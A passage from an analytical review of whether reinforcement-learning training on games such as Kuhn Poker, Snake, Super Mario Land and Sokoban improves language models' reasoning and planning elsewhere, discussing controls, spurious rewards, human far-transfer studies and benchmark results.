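The same researchers generated new arithmetic problems at random, so that none would have leaked into the training data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They concluded that leaked questions explain the success of random rewards on Qwen.

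Leaks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wu, Wang and colleagues found no sign that Qwen2.5-7B had memorised one group of KOR-Bench puzzles, yet random rewards raised its score on them from 27.2% to 53.6%. Correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. The arithmetic problems on which Mao and colleagues saw gains were also newly generated. Either way, a study of games should use questions written after the model's pretraining and measure the effect of random rewards.

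### Controls for a study of game training

The trained model should first be compared with the untrained model at its best. The trainer tries several prompts on practice questions, including prompts with worked examples, and picks the best one for each version of the model before running the final test. Otherwise, a better response to one awkward prompt can look like a new skill. Both versions also need the same number of attempts. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, found that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 if they get up to 1,024 tries at each problem. A rise in first-try accuracy may therefore mean that the model more reliably finds solutions it could already reach.

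A second copy of the model should get an equal amount of training on mathematics or code instead of games. If it improves as much as the game-trained copy at, say, scheduling deliveries, the benefit is not specific to games. A mathematics exam favours a copy trained on mathematics, so the game-trained copy could score lower on it even if some skill from the games had transferred.

To find out whether learning to win matters, the trainer can keep the game and change the reward. One copy of the model gets random rewards, and another gets a format-only reward for every legal, readable move, whoever wins. If these copies improve on the final test as much as the normally trained one, something other than better play caused the improvement. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine check. It also recommends testing several model families, which guards against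 mistaking a peculiarity of Qwen for a general effect of games. Much of the research on games, including SPIRAL and the study by He and colleagues, uses Qwen models.

Each kind of training also needs several runs, because chance affects which games the model plays and which moves it tries. Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo-2 checkpoint 16 times on answers from the earlier one. Its score rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best run, but the average gain was the 4.5 points mentioned above. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training a model to reason in Greek, estimates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each kind, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Few studies of games can do that many, so small differences between single runs are weak evidence.

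The trainer should choose when to stop training without looking at scores on the final test. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the trainer tests each on 100 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 5 points. If those errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average nearly 58%. Checkpoints from one run share many of their errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favours the trained model. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of questions removes this bias.

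Finally, both versions should answer the same questions, and the analysis should compare them question by question. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the trained model gets right, and c the number that only the untrained model gets right. The difference in accuracy and its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, are

d = (b − c)/n and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

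Suppose the untrained model answers 250 of 500 questions correctly and the trained one 270. Only the trained model is right on 30 questions (b), and only the untrained model is right on 10 (c). The difference is 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.25 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. If the analyst ignored the pairing, the interval would run from about −2 to 10, and a real improvement could be mistaken for noise. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions in each year's test set, one answer changes the score by 3.3 points, so even paired results are imprecise. The interval also accounts only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs.

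### Chess lessons, brain training and video games

Psychologists have asked the same question about people for over a century. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Chess may improve cognitive ability, or people with higher ability may be more likely to take up chess. To separate the two explanations, researchers teach chess to some people and compare them with a control group.

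Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled such experiments. Children who had chess lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on cognitive and school tests than children who did not, enough to move an average child to about the 63rd percentile. But nearly all the chess studies had a passive control group, which carried on as usual, so the chess players may have benefited from the novelty of the lessons or from expecting to improve. An active control group, which gets an equally engaging activity, accounts for this. Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 against passive groups and 0.03 against active ones. For training in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. The same training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 even against active groups.

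Gobet and Sala later combined results from 21,968 people. For far transfer, the average effect was 0.12 before any correction. It fell to 0.00 when they used only active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes. Some of the effects, in standard deviations:

| Training | All control groups, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected |
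|---|---|---|
| Chess (children) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Music (children) | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Working memory (adults) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games (adults) | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Other video games (adults) | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The corrected figure for chess comes from only three samples, but the results of direct tests are consistent with it. In *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017), Sala and Gobet compared 25 hours of chess lessons with 25 hours of draughts and with ordinary schooling, among 233 Italian pupils. On a mathematics test marked out of 6, the chess group averaged 1.64, the draughts group 1.75 and the ordinary schooling group 1.83. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Sala and Gobet also describe an English trial in which 1,965 pupils had a year of chess lessons. A year later, their exam results were no different from those of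 1,900 pupils who had no chess lessons.

Some researchers reject such a broad conclusion. Bavelier and Green (2024), in *Learning and Transfer*, put the benefit of action video games, mostly shooting games, at 0.3 to 0.35 standard deviations. Their comparison groups played other commercial video games, so a lack of active controls can't explain the result. Gobet and Sala answer that Bavelier and Green's studies found much larger effects than other laboratories did, and that some of those studies later needed corrections. EMJ's *Video Games Linked to Better Cognitive Ability* describes a newer meta-analysis with a result in between, a correlation of 0.088 in controlled trials, or about 0.18 standard deviations. Action games may well improve attention a little, but Bavelier and Green acknowledge that few studies have found benefits for planning and reasoning, which matter more for training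 AI models.

The evidence on people is a reason to be sceptical of far transfer in models, but it isn't conclusive. A common explanation for the human results is that transfer depends on the elements two tasks share. A chess master relies largely on thousands of remembered arrangements of pieces, which are useless in algebra. A language model writes out its reasoning in words, whether it is choosing a move or solving an equation, so training on a game might strengthen a step that both tasks use, such as checking each case in turn. The two tasks could therefore have more in common for a model than for a child.

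The experiments with random rewards and repeated attempts suggest that base models also have abilities they use unreliably, and a little training of almost any kind may bring these out. Improvement after game training is therefore more likely in a model than in a person, but it is also weaker evidence that the game taught anything. Models don't get excited about a new activity or expect to improve, as people do, so the comparison with other training has to rule out different causes, such as practice with the answer format. Models are easier to study than children in one respect, because a trainer can give identical copies of a model different training.

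The usual comparison of scores could also miss a benefit that appears only with practice. Bavelier and Green argue that action games mainly help people learn new tasks faster, and that the advantage may not appear at the first attempt. In one experiment, people who had played action games for 45 hours improved faster at two unfamiliar tasks than people who had played other games. Models can also differ in how much they gain from the same training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other 55%. A game-trained model might likewise score no higher on a new job at first and still learn it faster. To find out, a trainer would have to take versions of the model with and without game training, train both on the job, and compare their progress.

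## Does game training improve reasoning on problems that are not games?

Four recent studies trained small models on games and then tested them on mathematics, science questions or puzzles. Scores rose in all four, in some cases by about ten percentage points. Two of the studies also trained a copy of the model on mathematics, and that copy improved about as much. Game training seems to improve reasoning in small models, but most of the improvement is probably not specific to games.

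### How much scores rose

Liu and colleagues tested their SPIRAL models on eight benchmarks. Six test mathematics, including MATH-500 and two years of the AIME. The other two are multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond on graduate-level science and MMLU-Pro on many academic subjects. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.0% before training and 44.5% after 400 updates of self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker and the negotiation game. Its score on the AMC, an American school competition, rose from 42.4% to 61.6%. Three training runs with different random seeds averaged 44.5%, with a spread of about half a point, so one lucky run can't explain the gain.

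Another copy learned by imitation from 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. It reached 39.7%, and a set of 52,000 games did no better. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models (average scores in percent):

| Model | Untrained | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
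| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

Self-play raised the averages of the first three models, which are base models, by 8 to 10.5 points. The other three, which their developers had already fine-tuned, gained only 1 to 2 points. The last row averages the eight scores that Liu and colleagues print, because two of the averages they state for that model don't match those scores.

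In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a method they call ViGaL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on two games. In their version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10×10 board, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it has to identify whether an object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees between two pictures. Each game supplied 36,000 examples. The Snake positions came from games that another program had played, so the model practised judging single moves and never had to carry a plan through a whole game.

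Accuracy at Rotation rose from 47.4%, close to chance, to 71.9%. Outside the games, Xie and colleagues report higher scores on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, and on MMMU, a set of illustrated questions from many academic subjects. The model did not get worse at general image tasks. *Game-RL* similarly found that RL on questions from a wider set of 30 video games improved several vision models on seven benchmarks unrelated to the games.

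Xie and colleagues stress that their RL training included no equations or worked solutions. However, the Snake prompts included mathematical tips written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by its Manhattan distance (the number of steps across plus the number of steps up or down). Xie and colleagues found that prompt design was critical to the results, so part of the gain may come from practice in following such tips.

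### Games compared with mathematics and code

The best-controlled comparison comes from the GlyphBench study of September 2026. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, another on 100 difficult mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. All three had the same learning rate and made 1,024 attempts per update. Each copy was then given three attempts at the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers.

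| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.04 | |
| Code | 58.98 | 2.94 |
| Mathematics | 62.29 | 6.25 |
| Games | 63.48 | 7.44 |

Training on games raised scores by 1.19 points more than training on mathematics did, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. Mathematics alone produced 84% of the gain from games, so most of that gain doesn't depend on games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each copy of the model only once, so a second run of each could put mathematics ahead.

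The mathematics copy also trained on the same 100 problems throughout, while each game task kept generating new situations. If its training lasted 100 updates, it attempted every problem about a thousand times. Its reward rose quickly and then levelled off, as would be expected if it had little left to learn from those problems. A larger problem set might have closed or reversed the gap.

Eight of Reasoning Gym's 31 tasks are games, which suits a game-trained model. Game training still raised accuracy on the other 23 tasks from 48.5% to 58.1%, with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens.

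The small lead of game training over mathematics training depends on the limit on answer length and how answers are scored. Game training led when answers could be up to about 32,000 tokens long. Mathematics training led at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and at 16,000 the difference was too small to show which was better. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three attempts is right, mathematics training scored 74.7% and game training 74.2% at the longest limit, which is also too small a difference to show which was better.

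SPIRAL, by Liu and colleagues, compares two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, one trained on three small games and the other on 12,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics copy averaged 46.0% on the eight benchmarks, against 44.5% for the game copy, but it had an advantage because six of the benchmarks test mathematics. On the other two, the mathematics copy did better on GPQA-Diamond (43.7% against 40.1%) and the game copy did better on MMLU-Pro (58.5% against 56.8%). It is impressive that three small games came so close to thousands of mathematics problems, but this gives no reason to prefer games where good problems exist.

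Training on mathematics and then on games gave 48.1%, the best result. Games may add something that mathematics doesn't, or the extra training may have helped regardless of its content. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no copy of the model had a second round of mathematics instead of games.

Xie and colleagues compared ViGaL with MM-Eureka, a model trained by RL on a large collection of mathematics problems. ViGaL had the larger average gain on three visual mathematics tests. The models come from separate projects that differed in prompts and training data as well as in the use of games, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between copies of one model trained in the same way.

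GlyphBench training made little difference on harder and more practical tests. After training, the model scored 78.4% on MathArena, a collection of recent competition problems, compared with 78.6% before. Its score went from 9.6% to 7.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and from 8.0% to 8.9% on the related SWE-bench Pro. None of these changes is clearly different from zero. The uncertainty intervals rule out a gain as large as the one on Reasoning Gym, since their upper ends are 2.2 points for MathArena, zero for SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 points for SWE-bench Pro.

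### Rewarding reasoning that looks general

In Kuhn Poker, a model can win by reasoning that a King usually wins, or by calculating the average payoff of each option. A win earns the same reward either way, though only the calculation would be useful in mathematics. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tried to make training favour reasoning that would also work elsewhere. It kept SPIRAL's three games and had GPT-4 score the model's reasoning in two ways.

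The transferability score φ runs from 0 to 1. It is high for reasoning that uses general concepts, has a clear structure and appeals to explicit principles. The evolution score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens over the game, adapts to the opponent and remains consistent. If A is the ordinary SPIRAL advantage, the new one is

A′ = φA + 0.2ψ

Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.57. If its reasoning gets the highest scores, the advantage rises to 0.57 + 0.2 = 0.77. If the reasoning is entirely specific to the game and ψ is zero, the advantage falls to zero and the win has no effect on training.

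The formula treats defeats the same way, which is less obviously what a trainer would want. A defeat with an advantage of −1.33 keeps its full penalty if the reasoning was abstract, but gets no penalty if the reasoning was specific to the game. The score φ therefore makes the model learn mainly from games in which it reasoned abstractly, whether it won or lost. Only ψ directly rewards a way of reasoning. GPT-4's instructions for ψ also include marking down very short reasoning, so part of ψ's benefit may come from preventing the thinking collapse seen in SPIRAL.

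Training with STRATAGEM raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024 and from 50% to 60% on the AMC. When Feng and colleagues trained the same base model with ordinary SPIRAL, it scored 10% and 45%. Across the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, the averages work out at 33.1% for the untrained model, 37.5% for SPIRAL and 43.3% for STRATAGEM. On HumanEval, a programming test, the two methods scored almost the same (77.4% and 77.9%), well above the untrained model's 67.9%.

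STRATAGEM's advantage over SPIRAL is less certain than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues reported 44.5% for their own SPIRAL model, which is higher than STRATAGEM's score. The two papers score some tests differently, but the amount of training may matter more. Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours per run, while the original SPIRAL run used about 200 on faster chips. STRATAGEM may help a model learn more from a short run without raising the score it could reach with more training.

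The largest gains also amount to only a few questions. Ten points on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. Without ψ, the model solved two fewer problems on that test, one fewer on AIME 2025 and three fewer on the AMC, and the other six scores changed by at most 1.4 points. The weight of 0.2 for ψ was the best of five that Feng and colleagues tried on these same tests, which biases the results in favour of their method.

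Five graduate students rated samples of the models' reasoning during games without knowing which model had produced each one. They gave STRATAGEM 4.1 out of 5 for abstraction, compared with 3.2 for SPIRAL and 2.5 for the untrained model. STRATAGEM's training clearly changed how the model reasons about games, but there is much weaker evidence that it improved the model's mathematics more than ordinary self-play does.

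### Missing controls

None of the three studies of text games includes all the controls that a claim of transfer needs:

| Control | SPIRAL | STRATAGEM | GlyphBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on other material | 12,000 mathematics problems | None reported | 100 mathematics and 100 code problems |
| Random or format-only rewards | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Repeated runs of the main experiment | Three | None reported | None |
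| Model families | Qwen and Llama | Qwen | Qwen |
| Test questions | Published exams | Published exams | Newly generated puzzles |

The lack of runs with random rewards is the most serious gap, because Qwen models have improved at mathematics even when the rewards carried no information. SPIRAL provides a partial substitute by training copies to play Kuhn Poker against fixed opponents. These copies averaged 29.6% and 33.4%, below the untrained model's 34.0%, while self-play on the same game reached 43.4%. All the copies practised the same game and answer format, so that practice was not enough to produce the gain. Self-play with random rewards would still be a better test, because training against a fixed opponent may itself have harmed performance.

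Another weakness is that the papers measured starting scores differently. In the SPIRAL paper, Liu and colleagues gave worked examples to the untrained base model but not to the trained models, which makes the reported gain more credible. In the STRATAGEM paper, Feng and colleagues used prompts without examples. Untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4% on MATH-500 in the SPIRAL paper and 65.8% in the STRATAGEM paper. STRATAGEM's final score of 76.0% is a gain of 10.2 points from the lower starting score but only 2.6 from the higher one.

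### New habits of reasoning

Liu and colleagues think games teach habits that are also useful in mathematics. Suppose a player holds the Jack, the lowest card in Kuhn Poker, and the opponent bets. Folding loses one chip, while calling loses two because the Jack can't beat any other card. The trained model writes out both cases, compares them and folds. It approaches an equation with an unknown whole number n in a similar way, trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

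To measure these habits, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify their model's reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn Poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, their model analysed cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values (payoffs weighted by probability) in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve a gamble.

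Liu and colleagues describe these percentages as transfer rates, but similar rates in two activities don't show that one caused the other. Case analysis is common in mathematics anyway, and a copy of the model trained on mathematics might use it just as often. Liu and colleagues also concentrated on games that the model won, and one of their prompts asked GPT-4.1 to find the clearest examples of transfer. In one example, a science problem with three parts, the half-trained model already set out three tidy cases but got the final rounding wrong, so a model can pick up the layout of careful reasoning before its answers improve.

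ViGaL provides better evidence that specific skills transfer. Training on Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, while training on Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths. If the model had learned only to write its answers properly, both games should have helped with the same questions. But these skills are close to those each game trains, so the result supports transfer of particular skills more than a general improvement in reasoning.

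### Abilities the model already had

Game training may also bring out abilities that a model already had but used unreliably. The difference between base models and finished assistants in the SPIRAL results suggests this. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the same size as Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 74% before any game training, and self-play added only about one point, probably because the developers' ordinary fine-tuning had already brought out most of what games can.

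Self-play raised Octothinker-8B-Base's score on GPQA-Diamond from 22.1% to 33.8%, and on MMLU-Pro from 30.8% to 49.3%. Its GPQA-Diamond score before self-play was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must have been failing to give usable answers to some questions. Noughts and crosses can't teach a model chemistry or law, so the model must have had most of that knowledge already, and training made it better at using it or at stating an answer.

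Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked for new strategies more directly, though with training on mathematics instead of games. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after RL, and grouped them by strategy with a language model's help. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. RL mostly made the model concentrate on fewer of its existing strategies.

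Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 untrained answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search, a much faster method that repeatedly halves the search range. The untrained model may still use such strategies occasionally. If it uses one in 2% of its answers, a sample of 16 will miss it 72% of the time.

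Training that makes a rare strategy common can be valuable even if the model learns nothing new. On BoxNet, a puzzle in Reasoning Gym, mathematics training raised Qwen's first-try success from 3.8% to 9.9%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues found that, more often, first-try success rose while the share solved in 1,024 tries fell, because training had suppressed some rare strategies that worked.

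In the GlyphBench results, the copies trained on games and those trained on mathematics solved almost the same share of problems at least once in three attempts. This suggests that the two kinds of training bring out much the same abilities.

### Finishing the answer

The evidence is against another possible explanation, that a model scores higher because it writes longer answers and so does more reasoning. On Reasoning Gym, game training reduced the average answer from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. In SPIRAL, the reasoning for each move fell from about 4,100 tokens before training to 2,000 at the end.

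The shorter answers may explain much of the GlyphBench gain. The untrained model hit the 32,000-token limit in 22.6% of its attempts, and the game-trained copy in 6.5%. If slightly under half of the additional finished answers were correct, they would account for the whole 7.4-point improvement. Training on mathematics and code also left fewer answers unfinished, which fits the finding that most of the gain is not specific to games.

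Doubling the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 raised the untrained model's accuracy only from 54.2% to 56.0%, while the game-trained copy reached 62.6% with the shorter limit. The untrained model was probably reasoning without making progress on many problems. Learning to stop doing so is useful, but it's a more modest skill than planning or strategic thinking. A trainer could test how much this skill contributes to the improvement by rewarding a copy for finishing within the limit, whether or not it wins.

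I think most of the gains in these four studies came from training that brought out abilities the models already had and helped them finish more answers. Specific skills, such as handling coordinates, seem to have contributed less. These explanations overlap, since a model that checks cases in order may also reach an answer sooner.

### When training in one domain helps another

Research on RL outside games gives reason to expect limited transfer. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 RL-trained models with the models they started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy questions, with 40,000 problems each. Training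 on mathematics improved results on code, and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy questions also improved results on mathematics and code.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming proceed by definite steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. Board games also proceed by definite steps. If this explanation is right, game training should help more with algebra or logic puzzles than with legal advice. The gains on Reasoning Gym fit that prediction.

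The effect of training also depends on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Training on the same game could therefore raise one model's scores on other tasks and lower another's.

Their explanation is that RL changes which strategies a model prefers, and the new preferences spread to problems that the model represents in a similar way. For a single training problem, their formula reduces to

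q′(z) ∝ q(z) · [p′(z)/p(z)]ᶜ

Here p(z) and p′(z) are the probabilities of choosing strategy z on the training problem before and after RL, and q(z) and q′(z) are the same probabilities on a new problem. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. The exponent c measures how much the model's representations of the two problems overlap.

Suppose a model can either list cases or guess. Training on a game raises its probability of listing cases from 50% to 90% and lowers its probability of guessing from 50% to 10%, multiplying them by 1.8 and 0.2. On a mathematics problem, the model initially lists cases 30% of the time, and the overlap with the game is 0.5. The new weights are 0.3 × √1.8 ≈ 0.40 for listing cases and 0.7 × √0.2 ≈ 0.31 for guessing, so the model now lists cases about 56% of the time. With no overlap, it would still do so 30% of the time. If the mathematics problem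 called for a different approach, the same overlap would make the model worse at it. The formula comes from a simplified model of RL, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it on games, but it explains how the same training can help on one task and harm on another.

Transfer also depends on whether a model learns from answers it wrote itself, which is called on-policy training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, a 2026 conference paper, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved in other domains. In controlled experiments, on-policy training transferred better, whether it used RL or supervised fine-tuning. Imitating answers from another source changed the model's internal representations and outputs much more, and often damaged its general abilities.

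The SPIRAL results fit this account. Imitating Qwen3-32B's games, which is off-policy, improved the base models less than on-policy self-play did. It also lowered the average scores of DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, while self-play raised them slightly. But on-policy training doesn't always prevent losses, since Gemma also learned from its own answers in Cheng and colleagues' RL experiment and still got worse at some other tasks.

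A model trained by self-play learns from its own text, but it also learns from defeats and faces an improving opponent. Any of these differences could help explain its advantage over a model that imitates Qwen3-32B. To separate them, a trainer could have a copy of the model imitate only its own winning games. If that copy did as well as the one trained by self-play, learning from its own text would be enough to explain the advantage.

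## Does game training build long-horizon planning?

Long-horizon tasks, such as running a military campaign or a software project, take hundreds of decisions, and an early mistake may cause problems much later. Better planning on these tasks is one of the main benefits that sellers of game environments promise. RL makes models much better at long games, but there is little evidence that it also improves planning outside games. That evidence comes mainly from one small study with mixed results and one company's announcement.

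### What planning involves

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes planning as mapping a path from the current state to a goal and correcting course as new information appears. Doing this over a long task takes at least four abilities.

The planner first has to set subgoals. In Minecraft, a game about mining and building, the final enemy is the Ender Dragon. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 24 milestones on the way from having no items to killing it. The first ten lead from a log of wood, through wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, to a diamond.

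The planner also has to remember what it has done and learned. A player who stores supplies in a chest needs to know hours later where the chest is. This is difficult for a language model, which can read only a limited amount of text at once.

The model then has to notice when its plan is failing. The blog post *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes an agent playing Civilization, a strategy game about building an empire. The agent led in trade and had alliances on every border, but for about a hundred turns it missed the spread of French culture into every city on the map. By the time the agent recognised the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop the spread, and France won.

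Finally, the planner has to revise the plan instead of repeating what didn't work. A model may be good at some of these skills and bad at others, so a better score in a long game doesn't show which ones improved.

### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99.9% reliability the chance is 90%, and with 95% it is 0.6%.

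These figures assume that any mistake makes the model fail. If the model notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected one, and its chance of finishing rises from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many mistakes would raise it by the same amount.

A long horizon also makes RL harder. Many RL methods use a discount, γ, so that a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its full value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its value, so training would favour one point now over 150 points 500 steps later. A trainer can avoid this by setting γ to 1.

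The trainer still has to work out which moves earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. One win is little evidence of which of 300 moves mattered, so the trainer has to compare many games. When one opening at noughts and crosses wins 60% of games and another wins 45%, about 90 games with each are enough to tell the difference from chance. But if one move among 300 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the trainer needs about 20,000 games with that move and 20,000 without it. The Diplomacy run that Good Start Labs documented had 3,184 games, so it depended heavily on the rewards the model received during play.

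Much of the published evidence for transfer comes from games too short to pose these problems. Noughts and crosses lasts at most nine moves, with no more than five by either player, and a hand of Kuhn Poker has at most three actions. Earlier RL studies with models that read images used somewhat longer games. Two popular ones, small versions of Sokoban and Frozen Lake, last about 5 to 30 turns, according to *Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

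A long game doesn't necessarily involve much planning. The standard GlyphBench games can last up to 512 turns. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3.5-4B averaged 72.8 turns per game, while the stronger Qwen3.8-27B averaged only 23.9, probably because the weaker model spent many turns repeating actions that achieved nothing.

### A hundred turns of Super Mario Land

Shi and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on Super Mario Land, a game that takes more than 100 turns. The player runs and jumps through levels full of gaps and enemies. On each turn, the model received a picture of the screen, described what it saw, reasoned about what to do and named up to two buttons to press. The reward was the distance Mario moved forward during that turn.

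The first experiment compared training methods on one difficult stretch of the first level. GRPO, which compares whole groups of attempts, was unstable and gained little. So was Reinforce++, another method without a critic. An older algorithm called PPO did much better with a critic that predicts, from the current screen, how much reward is still to come. In its simplest form, the advantage of one turn is then

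A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the turn, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's predictions before and after it. Suppose Mario is standing in front of a pipe, and the critic predicts that he will advance another 300 units. He jumps over the pipe, moving 20 units, and the critic now predicts another 400. Without a discount, the advantage of the jump is 20 + 400 − 300 = 120. The jump gets this credit immediately, even if Mario falls into a gap fifty turns later.

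The critic used to train a language model is often another language model, which nearly doubles the memory and computation needed. Shi and colleagues used a small image-recognition network instead. They also ignored turns with a negative advantage, which made training more stable.

For the main experiment, they first had the model imitate explanations that OpenAI's o3 had written for about 5,000 frames from two walkthrough videos. They then trained it by RL on five levels. Harder levels produce less training data because attempts are shorter, so the program played them more often. Average progress rose from 270 units to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. The best existing model they tested, GLM-4.6V, reached 513. With RL alone, the model reached 1,355, so most of the gain came from playing.

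The model improved less in unfamiliar situations. It did 41.5% better than the untrained model on five levels it had not trained on, and 23.1% better on the 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., a related game that looks different. Even on the training levels, the gain was 32.2% when Mario started from positions that Shi and colleagues picked by hand, compared with more than fivefold from the start of the level. Some of those positions may have been harder, but the gap suggests that the model had partly learned the routes it practised.

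Outside games, the model's scores barely changed. They went from 69.0% to 70.8% on MMMU and from 54.6% to 53.5% on the mathematics test MathVision, and stayed at 71.1% on RealWorldQA, which tests understanding of photographs of everyday scenes. This should reassure trainers who worry that millions of turns of Mario will damage a model. But these tests consist of single questions, so they don't measure whether the model became better at long tasks.

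The game may also have given the model little practice in planning. The model saw only the current screen, with no earlier frames or notes, so it couldn't remember a plan from one turn to the next. It was also rewarded immediately for every step forward. *Odysseus* shows that RL can make a model reliable over a long series of short decisions, which is useful, but the training hardly exercised most of the four abilities.

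### Sokoban, Tetris and online shopping

Sokoban requires more foresight in fewer moves. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck and the puzzle is lost. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a study of language models and video games, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban with a 6×6 board and another on a version of Tetris with a 4×4 board and two kinds of block.

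They then tested both copies on other tasks. Blocksworld is a classic planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description. In GSM8K it solves school mathematics problems, and in BIRD it writes database queries.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
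| Sokoban, 8×8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1D | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, one try | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban raised scores on two versions of a planning problem and on a shopping task, but not on mathematics. At first sight, this is the pattern we would expect if planning had transferred, and the researchers conclude that spatial reasoning and planning habits carried over.

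The Blocksworld results suggest a narrower explanation, that the model may have learned to read layouts of objects on a board, which would let it use planning ability it already had. If the three versions pose the same kind of stacking problem, a better planner should do better on all of them. But scores rose a lot on the 1D and 2D versions, where the untrained model did badly, and hardly changed on the text version, where it already did well. Sokoban also presents its puzzles as a layout of objects on a board.

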